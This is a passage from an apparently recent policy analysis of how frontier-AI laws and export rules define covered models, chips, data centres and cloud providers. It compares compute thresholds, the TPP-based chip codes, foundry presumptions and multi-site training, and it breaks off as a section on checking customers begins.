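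A laboratory that spent 3 billion dollars on AI over three years and earned 200 million would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. If it had spent the same amount but had nothing to sell yet, it would avoid the heavier duties under both. Investors do fund such research companies, and a company with no customers can still train a dangerous model. Spending is a better measure than revenue of what a laboratory can build, although a revenue condition does protect small businesses.

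The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawyers disagree slightly about whether New York's RAISE Act covers only models whose computing cost more than 100 million dollars. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this condition, and an earlier print of the act from the New York State Senate contains it, but Latham & Watkins call the thresholds of the three state laws "materially identical". The legislature most likely dropped the cost condition when it amended the act to match California's.

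For now, the cost condition would change little. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100 hours at half the chip's peak speed, which costs $112 million at an assumed $2 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, however, the cost condition would exempt more and more runs above 10^26 operations.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also applies its safety duties from 10^26 operations.

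The European Union sets a lower threshold and uses it differently. A model that can generate language, images or video generally counts as "general-purpose" above 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and places it in the stricter class of models with "systemic risk". The developer can contest this classification with evidence such as test scores, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet the stricter duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk and that the developer has to keep managing it.

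The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute than the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can therefore exempt models above the threshold and add models below it. The American laws and bills in the table have no equivalent, so test results cannot change whether a model is covered.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Freshfields explains that a company that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model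 with systemic risk.

The FRONTIER Act has no such minimum. It counts the original run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a small company that slightly adapts an open model above 10^26 could be legally treated as having trained a frontier model. The size tests would exempt it from the heavier duties. The act requires the new Under Secretary to write criteria for "substantial" modifications, but these concern new assessments of a model already covered, not who counts as a developer.

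### How many models exceed each threshold

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 operations or more, and 22 others that might have been. Only two of its estimates were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was built to be very large, was estimated at 6.4 × 10^25. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered many of the industry's leading models, while the American threshold of 10^26 covered almost none.

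In mid-2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations of training compute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from about 10 to 80. For 2030 its middle projection was 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528. The projection extends past trends in spending, chip performance and the number of models that developers publish each year. It counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer releases, and includes only models notable enough for Epoch's database.

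All these counts are rough, because many developers no longer publish what an outsider would need to calculate training compute. Epoch estimated the compute of many of the 33 models from their test scores. On models with known training compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

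Secrecy also limits what outsiders know about the largest models. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Yet Anthropic alone spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of that paid for serving customers, but developers have probably trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing the figures. A regulator that wants a reliable count will have to require developers to report them.

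### What a compute threshold misses

Critics of compute thresholds say that a fixed threshold will cover too many models over time, because computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. They also say it will miss models that matter, because developers find ways to get the same capability with less computing. By 2030, a threshold of 10^26 operations might do both, covering 200 ordinary models and leaving out a smaller one with the skills that worried legislators in 2024.

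Better algorithms are one cause. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, although o3-mini was probably trained with well below 10^26 operations. More recent figures also suggest that capability spreads quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch also estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Neither figure measures training compute directly. But if companies with fewer chips can catch up in half a year, a dangerous skill that first appears in models above the threshold may soon appear in models below it.

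Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, makes catching up easier. Suppose a large "teacher" model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller "student". Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so this step takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the student, which has 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens takes another 6 × 10^24. The total, 8 × 10^24, is below even the European threshold, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate the text but not the compute used to train the teacher. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered any student distilled from a frontier model and similar to it in capability. That useful clause is gone if the state's thresholds now match those of California and Illinois.

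Laws that count later training include reinforcement learning in the total, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect new methods of this kind to need much less computing than earlier training did for the same progress. The same number of operations would then no longer mean the same gain in capability. OpenAI's releases are consistent with this expectation. Each new GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of initial training to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern after the very large GPT-4.5 had a disappointing reception.

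A model can also do more computing when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before replying, and it gets better results on many tasks when it has more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. No training threshold counts computing after release. That gap is growing, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A regulator that looks only at training figures would have no chance of noticing this computing, but because it needs chips, a regulator that also supervises data centres and cloud companies would have some chance.

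Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, used to select models for a closer review that determines whether they are dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what legislators care about and what can be measured. *Beyond Training* is critical of thresholds but still considers them useful for picking out models for attention during training. Thresholds also exempt most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

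The reply is convincing about harmless models that cross the threshold, because the reports and tests required of their developers cost little compared with training at that scale. It is much less convincing about dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because a first filter should catch every model that needs a closer look. The EU can designate such models, although it has been slow to prepare to do so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had moved the criteria for designation down its list of priorities in an internal document. The American bills have no way to cover these models, and rely on the largest models remaining the most dangerous.

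### Tests based on capability or on the company

Legislators could ignore training compute and define a frontier model by what it can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already set capability thresholds in their own safety policies that trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. One such threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It would cover any model with that ability, including a small distilled one, and exempt larger models that lack it.

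Capability, however, has serious drawbacks as a condition for applying a law. A developer would learn whether the law applied only after training and testing the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would give developers a legal reason to run fewer tests, since finding a dangerous skill would bring them under it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of the relevant properties, such as a tendency to deceive. One purpose of regulation is to settle these questions, so it is awkward for a law's coverage to depend on the answers.

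Trump's June 2026 order also avoids a fixed compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring. An official with access to classified tests can judge capability better than a formula can. This flexibility does little harm in a voluntary scheme, but under a law with penalties, developers would need to know the criteria in advance. They also have reason to want the criteria in writing after the letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June.

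Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be accountable for all its risky activity, including what no definition of a model can cover, such as poor protection of a secret training method or careless vetting of staff. It couldn't avoid regulation by splitting its work among many small models, and nobody would need to decide which operations count as training. They compare this to bank supervision, where a firm's products change constantly and the safety of each depends on how the whole firm is run. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so the threshold would need revising less often.

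This argument is strong for the companies at the frontier today but weaker for others. A small firm that distils a dangerous model from a larger one might spend only a few million dollars, so a company test would miss it just as a compute threshold does. Spending figures can also be as open to dispute as counts of computing operations, since a company that sells advertising, phones and AI has some choice about which costs it assigns to each business. But accountants have long experience with that problem, and tax authorities and investors already check the same books.

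The FRONTIER Act and the state laws consider a developer's size only if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, which keeps the main weakness of the compute threshold. A company could spend 20 billion dollars on many highly capable models, keep each just below the threshold, and remain outside the act. Congress could fix this by covering any developer that either crosses the compute threshold or spends enough on AI. It could also extend a covered company's safety duties to its smaller models when they are comparably capable. Most leading developers probably meet both tests already, so covering developers that meet either one would add little to their obligations, and it would remove a reason to design models to stay below the threshold.

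### Who may change the threshold

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would grow 25-fold in the two years between the reviews that both American bills provide for.

Under the 2024 Senate bill, the Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' capacity to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Only Congress could have adopted them. This keeps an important decision with elected legislators, but Congress has yet to pass any frontier AI law and probably won't pass a new one every two years. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* took a similar approach, with a state department recommending new definitions.

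The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public comment and with at least 180 days' notice. The ban on lowering them protects companies from an agency that gradually extends its reach. Raising them would let the office drop older and less capable models as their number grows. If Epoch's middle projection is right, an office with few staff will need that power well before 2030.

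However, the same section directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithms into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could now help someone build a weapon, the Under Secretary would have no power to include them and would have to ask Congress to do so.

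The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and add other measures, such as test scores, without a new law. The AI Act requires it to keep the threshold up to date, but it has not acted quickly. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would release some developers from their duties just as enforcement began, while leaving it unchanged would spread the AI Office's staff over models that are no longer near the frontier.

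A better arrangement for the United States would let the Under Secretary raise the general threshold and also designate individual models below it, on published evidence and with a right of appeal. Small companies would keep the one-way rule's protection, because an official could not extend coverage to a whole class of models at once. The office could still act when a test showed that a particular small model was dangerous.

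## Deciding which chips, data centres and cloud companies are covered

The 2024 Senate bill defined chips by export codes, data centres by a fixed speed and cloud companies by the kind of service they sell. Only the definition of chips could have changed without a new act of Congress. The bill would have left some companies unsure whether it covered them, even though hardware seems easier to define than a frontier model. A chip has a published speed, and an inspector can count the servers in a building.

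### Export codes as a definition of chips

The Commerce Department's list of controlled goods gives every entry an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits for the entry. The bill's text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a "covered" circuit as a chip classified under 3A090 or 3A001, or a computer or other product classified under 4A090 or 4A003.

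| Code | What it covers | How the export rules measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | Advanced chips and, since December 2024, the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them | Processing speed, and speed relative to chip area; bandwidth relative to area for memory |
| 4A090 | Servers and other computers containing advanced chips | By the chips inside |
| 3A001 | Many kinds of electronics, including radiation-hardened chips for satellites | A separate test for each item |
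| 4A003 | High-performance computers | Speed at 64-bit arithmetic |

Borrowing these codes is useful because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps them current. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090 a year after the agency created it, and a law that cited the code would have followed the change. BIS has revised older entries too. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a measure of computer speed that counted millions of theoretical operations per second with one that counts weighted trillions. Congress could hardly keep up with such revisions. Exporters also already know their products' codes, so they would not have to classify anything twice.

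The drawback is that the codes serve other purposes. Code 3A001 also lists batteries and vacuum tubes. The bill excludes these by covering only "integrated circuits" under that code, but it would still cover radiation-hardened chips and the converters that radar sets use to turn radio signals into digital data. Nobody trains language models on these parts, yet their makers would have had to follow standards for checking customers that were written with AI in mind. Code 4A003 is based on performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which weather and physics simulations need, whereas AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

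The drafters probably included 3A001 and 4A003 because of the 2023 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a ".z" paragraph to nine existing codes for products that fall under those codes but are as fast as an advanced chip. The bill could have cited only the .z paragraphs of 3A001 and 4A003. It also omits two of the nine codes, 5A002 and 5A992. A fast chip or server with certain encryption functions can fall under 5A002.z or 5A992.z, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats products under those paragraphs as advanced computing items. A seller could argue that the bill doesn't cover such a server. Referring to any product that meets the performance limits of 3A090 would have solved both problems.

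If a domestic safety law borrows export-control codes, changes in export policy can also change what the law covers. If an administration raised the limits in 3A090 to help American companies sell abroad, the safety law would cover fewer chips. BIS can also remove a code entirely. In January 2025 it created 4E091 for the weights of certain AI models, then announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule containing the code. BIS removed the code in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A statute that used 4E091 to define dangerous model weights would therefore no longer cover any.

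### Total processing performance and performance density

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip that performs a given number of 16-bit operations per second can often perform twice as many at 8 bits. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits:

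989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

If the results differ, the highest counts. BIS ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some multiplications by zero.

Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000.

BIS uses performance density as well as TPP, because under a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to connect. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Since October 2023, paragraph (a) of 3A090 has covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Paragraph (b) covers data-centre chips with somewhat lower TPP or performance density.

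| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Position under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Above the main limit |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 19 | Far above the main limit |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Covered because of its density |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Just below both paragraphs |

The L4 is a small card that data centres use to run finished models and process video. The density test covers it even though its TPP is an eighth of the H100's. Some chips not designed for data centres also exceed the main limit, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300. The Senate bill set no minimum quantity for sellers. Read literally, it would have applied the same customer-check standards to a student who sold a used gaming card to a foreign classmate as to Nvidia. The office could have written lighter standards for small sales, but the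 bill gave it no express power to exempt them.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It also made a similar version of the H100, the H800, and could legally sell both to China without a licence. Slower connections make large training runs less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and V3 was competitive with leading American models.

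The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips designed to stay under its earlier limit on connection speed offered "nearly comparable" capability for training. Its 2023 rule dropped that limit and added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20. Paragraph (b) of the rule starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is just below 2,400 and its density is just below 3.2. Nvidia kept the density down by using a chip as large as the H100's with most of its arithmetic capacity unavailable. For gamers in China, it sold the RTX 4090D, which has a TPP of about 4,700, just under the main limit.

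The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the new limits did make a legal chip much worse for training. The gap is smaller for running models. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the original H100 does. TPP does not measure memory performance, but BIS has since started to take it into account, for instance in a January 2026 rule on sales to China that limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP (Federal Register, 2026).

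Manufacturers can design chips to fall just within any published limit. The limits still had some effect, since the legal chips lost some capability with each redesign. But BIS took a year to respond to the A800, and companies bought large numbers of legal chips in the meantime. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the agency itself replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

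Commenters on the 2022 rule also complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. A manufacturer can now work out a chip's TPP from its own datasheet, but outsiders have to trust that the datasheet is accurate.

### The presumption about chips from foundries

A foundry relies on its customer to tell it what a chip can do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, contracts can forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file it may struggle to predict the chip's performance. The foundry may also send unfinished chips to a separate company for packaging, which means enclosing them in a protective case and connecting them to memory or other chips. A customer could order chips within the limits and have the packager combine them into a product that exceeds those limits.

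In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC in a Huawei AI product, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The processor reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

At the time, BIS told foundries in its guidance to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the limits, such as the L4's processor, which has about 36 billion.

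In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. It now presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer is an advanced chip for data centres under 3A090. The foundry or packager needs a licence wherever the rules require one for such chips, unless it can overcome the presumption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out the original ways of doing so:

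- A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorised", attests that the chip is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager that BIS has approved attests to the same count.

A higher count, starting at 35 billion, applies later to chips without high-bandwidth memory.

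The transistor count is an estimate, equal to the chip's area multiplied by the number of transistors the manufacturing process fits into each square millimetre. At 130 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up about 230 square millimetres, roughly a quarter of the largest chip that standard machines can print. The foundry knows the area and density without opening the design file. BIS chose this measure because foundries and packagers can check it but often cannot check a chip's speed. The measure also meant that a few foundries would do most of the reporting on a much larger number of designers.

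BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could be authorised if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their orders, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. Since April 2026, companies have also had to apply to BIS for approval to be authorised, and that status ends 180 days after the company applies. Smaller designers that were neither approved nor authorised relied on the transistor count.

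In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that option for many of them. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence to receive advanced chips. These include China, Russia and five countries that the same rule added because of a high risk of diversion: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A designer located in one of these countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or the packager and instead needs approved or authorised status (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using front companies in South-East Asia to order AI chips in pieces below the transistor limit.

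Under the new rule, a foundry will generally need a licence to send a processor made at these generations to a designer with a Chinese parent, even if the processor is meant for a car or a phone, because BIS doesn't approve such designers. A genuine Malaysian start-up can apply for approval, but it has to pass a review by several US agencies before a foundry can treat its small chip as harmless. South Korea's packaging industry also stands to lose business, since six of the 24 packagers that BIS had approved are Korean and the approval is now worth less.

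Checking ownership is a reasonable response to customers who lie about their products, but they can also lie about who owns them. A front company in a country outside the list can still use the transistor count if it conceals its parent. The presumption is therefore only as effective as the foundry's investigation of who owns its customer.

BIS's rule, issued less than a month after the Senate bill, would also have affected that bill. Because the bill covered chips "classified under" 3A090, an ordinary processor whose designer could not overcome the presumption might have become a covered circuit under the bill. A law that automatically follows changes to an export-control code adopts them even when they don't suit its purpose.

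### The threshold for data centres

The bill defined a covered data centre as "physically co-located machines" with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second". Dividing that figure by the H100's 16-bit speed gives the number of chips:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

The chips would cost about $3 billion, assuming a price of about $30,000 each. An eight-chip unit draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the chips would need about 129 megawatts in total, not counting cooling.

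The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the bill doesn't specify a precision. At 8 bits the same chip is twice as fast, so 50,500 of them would be enough. The reference to integer operations suggests that the drafters wanted to count 8-bit arithmetic. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest they meant the fastest format a chip supports, perhaps including the speeds for sparse data that BIS ignores. Newer chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which widens the range further.

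| How operations are counted | H100s needed | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 22,000 |
| 8-bit, sparse data | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 11,000 |
| 4-bit, sparse data | Not supported | 5,600 |

A site with B200s could therefore be covered at about 10 megawatts of server power or only at 80, depending on how a court read the sentence. Setting the threshold in TPP would have avoided this ambiguity, because the total for H100s is about the same whichever precision the owner uses. At 16 bits, the bill's threshold equals 1.6 billion TPP. The drafters had this measure available, since the bill already relied on TPP indirectly through 3A090.

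The bill takes its figure from Biden's 2023 order but changes the wording around it. The order covered machines in one data centre connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The bill describes the covered machines as "including" those with such connections, so network speed no longer seems to matter. A warehouse of unconnected servers could qualify, although nobody could efficiently train a large model on it. BIS proposed its own reporting rule for computing clusters in September 2024, as Insurance Journal reported. The proposed text raised the connection threshold to 300 gigabits per second and excluded sparse-data speeds, which made it clearer than the bill that followed. BIS never finalised the rule.

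A site at the 16-bit threshold can train a covered model quickly. Large training runs often reach about 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The bill's threshold covers the largest sites but misses smaller ones that can also train a model the bill covers. A site with half the threshold capacity needs 58 days to train one, and a site with a tenth needs 290. To cover every site that could train a model of 10^26 operations within 90 days, the threshold would have to be about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 32,500 H100s.

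No US rule requires owners to report such sites, so no official count exists. In 2024 xAI opened its Colossus site in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, which put it about 1 per cent below the threshold at 16-bit precision and at almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. It doubled the number of chips within months. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it was operating nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic in Project Rainier. Each chip can perform 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so their combined capacity is more than three times the threshold, though Amazon spread them over more than one data centre. Developers and cloud companies have built much more since. Dozens of sites probably now qualify at 16-bit precision, and perhaps hundreds at the lowest precision, but these numbers are guesses based on announcements.

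The number of data centres that can perform 10^20 operations per second will keep growing, because each generation of chips lets a smaller building reach that speed. The bill required a review every two years, but only of its definition of a frontier model, so the review would not have alerted Congress to this problem.

### What registration would reveal

An owner would have reported only each covered data centre's location and the owner's name. Biden's order had also asked for the amount of computing power at each site. Without that figure, officials could not have distinguished a site that barely qualified from one ten times as large, or estimated how long a training run there would take.

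The bill also didn't require disclosure of who operates the site, which companies use it, what chips it contains or which other sites it is connected to. Nor did it require reports of construction plans or later expansion. Its list of required facts begins with "shall include", so the office could have asked for more through its reporting procedures. A company that objected would have argued that Congress had deliberately kept the list short.

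Even the owner's name may reveal little, because investors often buy chips through a separate financing company that leases them to a developer, and the register would then show a name that nobody recognises. Shared buildings raise another problem. The bill defines a data centre as a set of machines and places the duty to report on the person who owns it. If ten tenants each own a tenth of the machines in a building and the landlord owns none, it's unclear whether any of the tenants would have to report.

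Registration would still have helped officials find sites that nobody advertises, though they could find most of the biggest American sites without it, because owners announce them and satellite images show them. It would also have given investigators a list to compare with chip sales and electricity connections, and a missing entry could itself be evidence of a violation. Sending in an address would take little effort for an owner with billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the decision to drop computing power from the form is hard to understand. A useful register would add the operator, the number and type of chips, and any fast connections to other sites.

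### Training across several sites

The phrase "physically co-located" reflects an assumption that a developer trains a model in one place, which was already out of date when Romney introduced the bill. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same training run.

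In the simplest arrangement, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites then exchange their proposed adjustments to the weights, average them, and continue from the same new version. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes per adjustment, one exchange is 800 gigabytes and takes 64 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. That is far too long to do after every training step, which might take only ten seconds. Developers can install faster links between nearby sites or exchange adjustments less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each site trained alone for about 500 steps between exchanges. At ten seconds a step, a 64-second exchange would add only about 1 per cent to the training time.

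The original DiLoCo experiments used small models, so they do not show that a company could train a frontier model this way without losing quality. But a developer with fast private links between its sites doesn't need to limit how often they exchange data. Suppose it has two sites with 60,000 H100s each. Measured separately by 16-bit performance, each site is at about 60 per cent of the bill's threshold, so neither would have to be registered. Together they would perform 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, or in 33 days if the distance between them reduced that to 30 per cent.

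The bill is also unclear about what counts as one location. Large campuses often have several data-centre buildings, sometimes under different owners, and an owner who wanted to avoid registration could describe each building as a separate location.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and combines the capacity of "linked data centers" when applying it. According to Morrison Foerster, the term covers facilities whose network lets them operate as one by pooling resources, spreading work and copying data between sites. A test like this would count a developer's two linked sites together, but it could also treat much of a large cloud company's network as one data centre, since such companies routinely move work between sites.

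That breadth could be expensive for an export licence but would do little harm for a register, because the company would only have to send a longer list of addresses. Congress could require owners to register every site above a tenth of the bill's threshold and to name the sites connected to each. The office could then calculate their combined capacity, so an owner would gain little by dividing a large site in two.

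### Which businesses count as cloud providers

The bill covered anyone who "sells or makes otherwise available" cloud-based processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". This definition of an IaaS provider closely follows Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers. Hackers rent ordinary servers, so the order didn't need to mention advanced chips or large amounts of computing. The bill had a different purpose but kept the broad definition, so a company renting out small web servers for 5 dollars a month would have been an IaaS provider, as would one renting out 50,000 H100s.

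A reseller that buys time on Amazon's servers and sells it under its own brand is covered, since the definition doesn't require a provider to own any hardware. Amazon is covered too, but its customer is the reseller, so the reseller may be the only one that knows who is using the chips. An agent that only introduces customers to Amazon for a commission is probably not covered, because the customer signs a contract with Amazon and gets the service from Amazon.

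The definition clearly includes a start-up that rents H100s by the hour and lets customers install their own software. It probably includes an online marketplace through which strangers rent out spare chips, because the marketplace makes the processing available. A person who lists four graphics cards there might be a provider as well. A start-up that leases servers and delivers them to the customer's own building isn't offering a cloud-based service, and it may not be a "seller" either, since it hasn't sold the chips. A foreign customer could then have advanced chips on its premises without anyone being responsible for checking who it was. The phrase "sells, leases or otherwise transfers" would have closed this gap.

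Colocation companies rent out space in buildings with power, cooling and network connections, and tenants bring their own servers. The companies sell no processing or storage. The definition of an IaaS provider includes "networks" among the resources, but tenants run their software on their own machines, so a colocation company is most likely not an IaaS provider. As a landlord, it would not have had to register the site either. Yet it knows who its tenants are and how much electricity each one uses, and a tenant drawing 100 megawatts for AI servers is worth knowing about. Congress could have asked colocation companies to report very large tenants without requiring them to inspect anyone's software.

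A developer that trained models only in its own data centre had no cloud customers, so it was not a provider under the bill, although Heim and colleagues would have counted it as one. The bill's duties for frontier models and large data centres still applied to the developer. If it rented spare capacity to another company, it would become a provider for that part of its business. It is less clear what would happen if the laboratory and the data centre were separate subsidiaries that charged each other, because the bill did not define "customer".

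A company that sells only access to a finished model is generally outside the definition, because its customers just send prompts to the company's own software and receive answers. But many AI services now also let customers run code. A chatbot that runs a program the user has uploaded arguably gives the user processing power, however little, to run software of their choice, and the bill set no minimum amount.

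Training services are harder to classify. Tinker, which the start-up Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, lets customers design a training procedure and run it from their own computers, using a fixed set of commands to have the start-up's servers do the intensive computation. Customers can substantially change a model without installing software on those servers, so the service may fall outside the definition. Yet it matters far more than a rented web server to a regulator who wants to know who is training models.

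BIS has used the term "IaaS" more broadly than the bill did. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register refers to IaaS as "including AI model training and inference", which would cover training services and perhaps access to finished models. Its November rule doesn't depend on the term. BIS says the test is whether a data centre gives certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". This test suits resellers and training services better because it applies whatever the service is called, but companies will need guidance on whether answering a customer's prompts counts as giving access to computing power.

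A domestic law could use the same idea with a higher threshold. It could cover any company that lets one customer use more than a set number of TPP-hours of advanced computing in a month, whether the company owns the chips, leases them or resells time on them. One hour on an H100 would count as 15,800 TPP-hours. The web host would have no duties, and the training service would have them only once a customer exceeded the threshold. Customers could still stay under it by dividing their orders among several providers, so the regulator would need providers to record each customer's identity and owners.

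## Checking the customers of chip sellers and cloud companies

A chip seller or cloud company can tell a regulator who is using advanced chips only if it has found out itself. Banks have had to investigate their customers for decades under know-your-customer rules, and proposals for chips and cloud computing borrow heavily from those rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Three years later, these companies still have no general duty to do so.

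A full customer check has seven steps:

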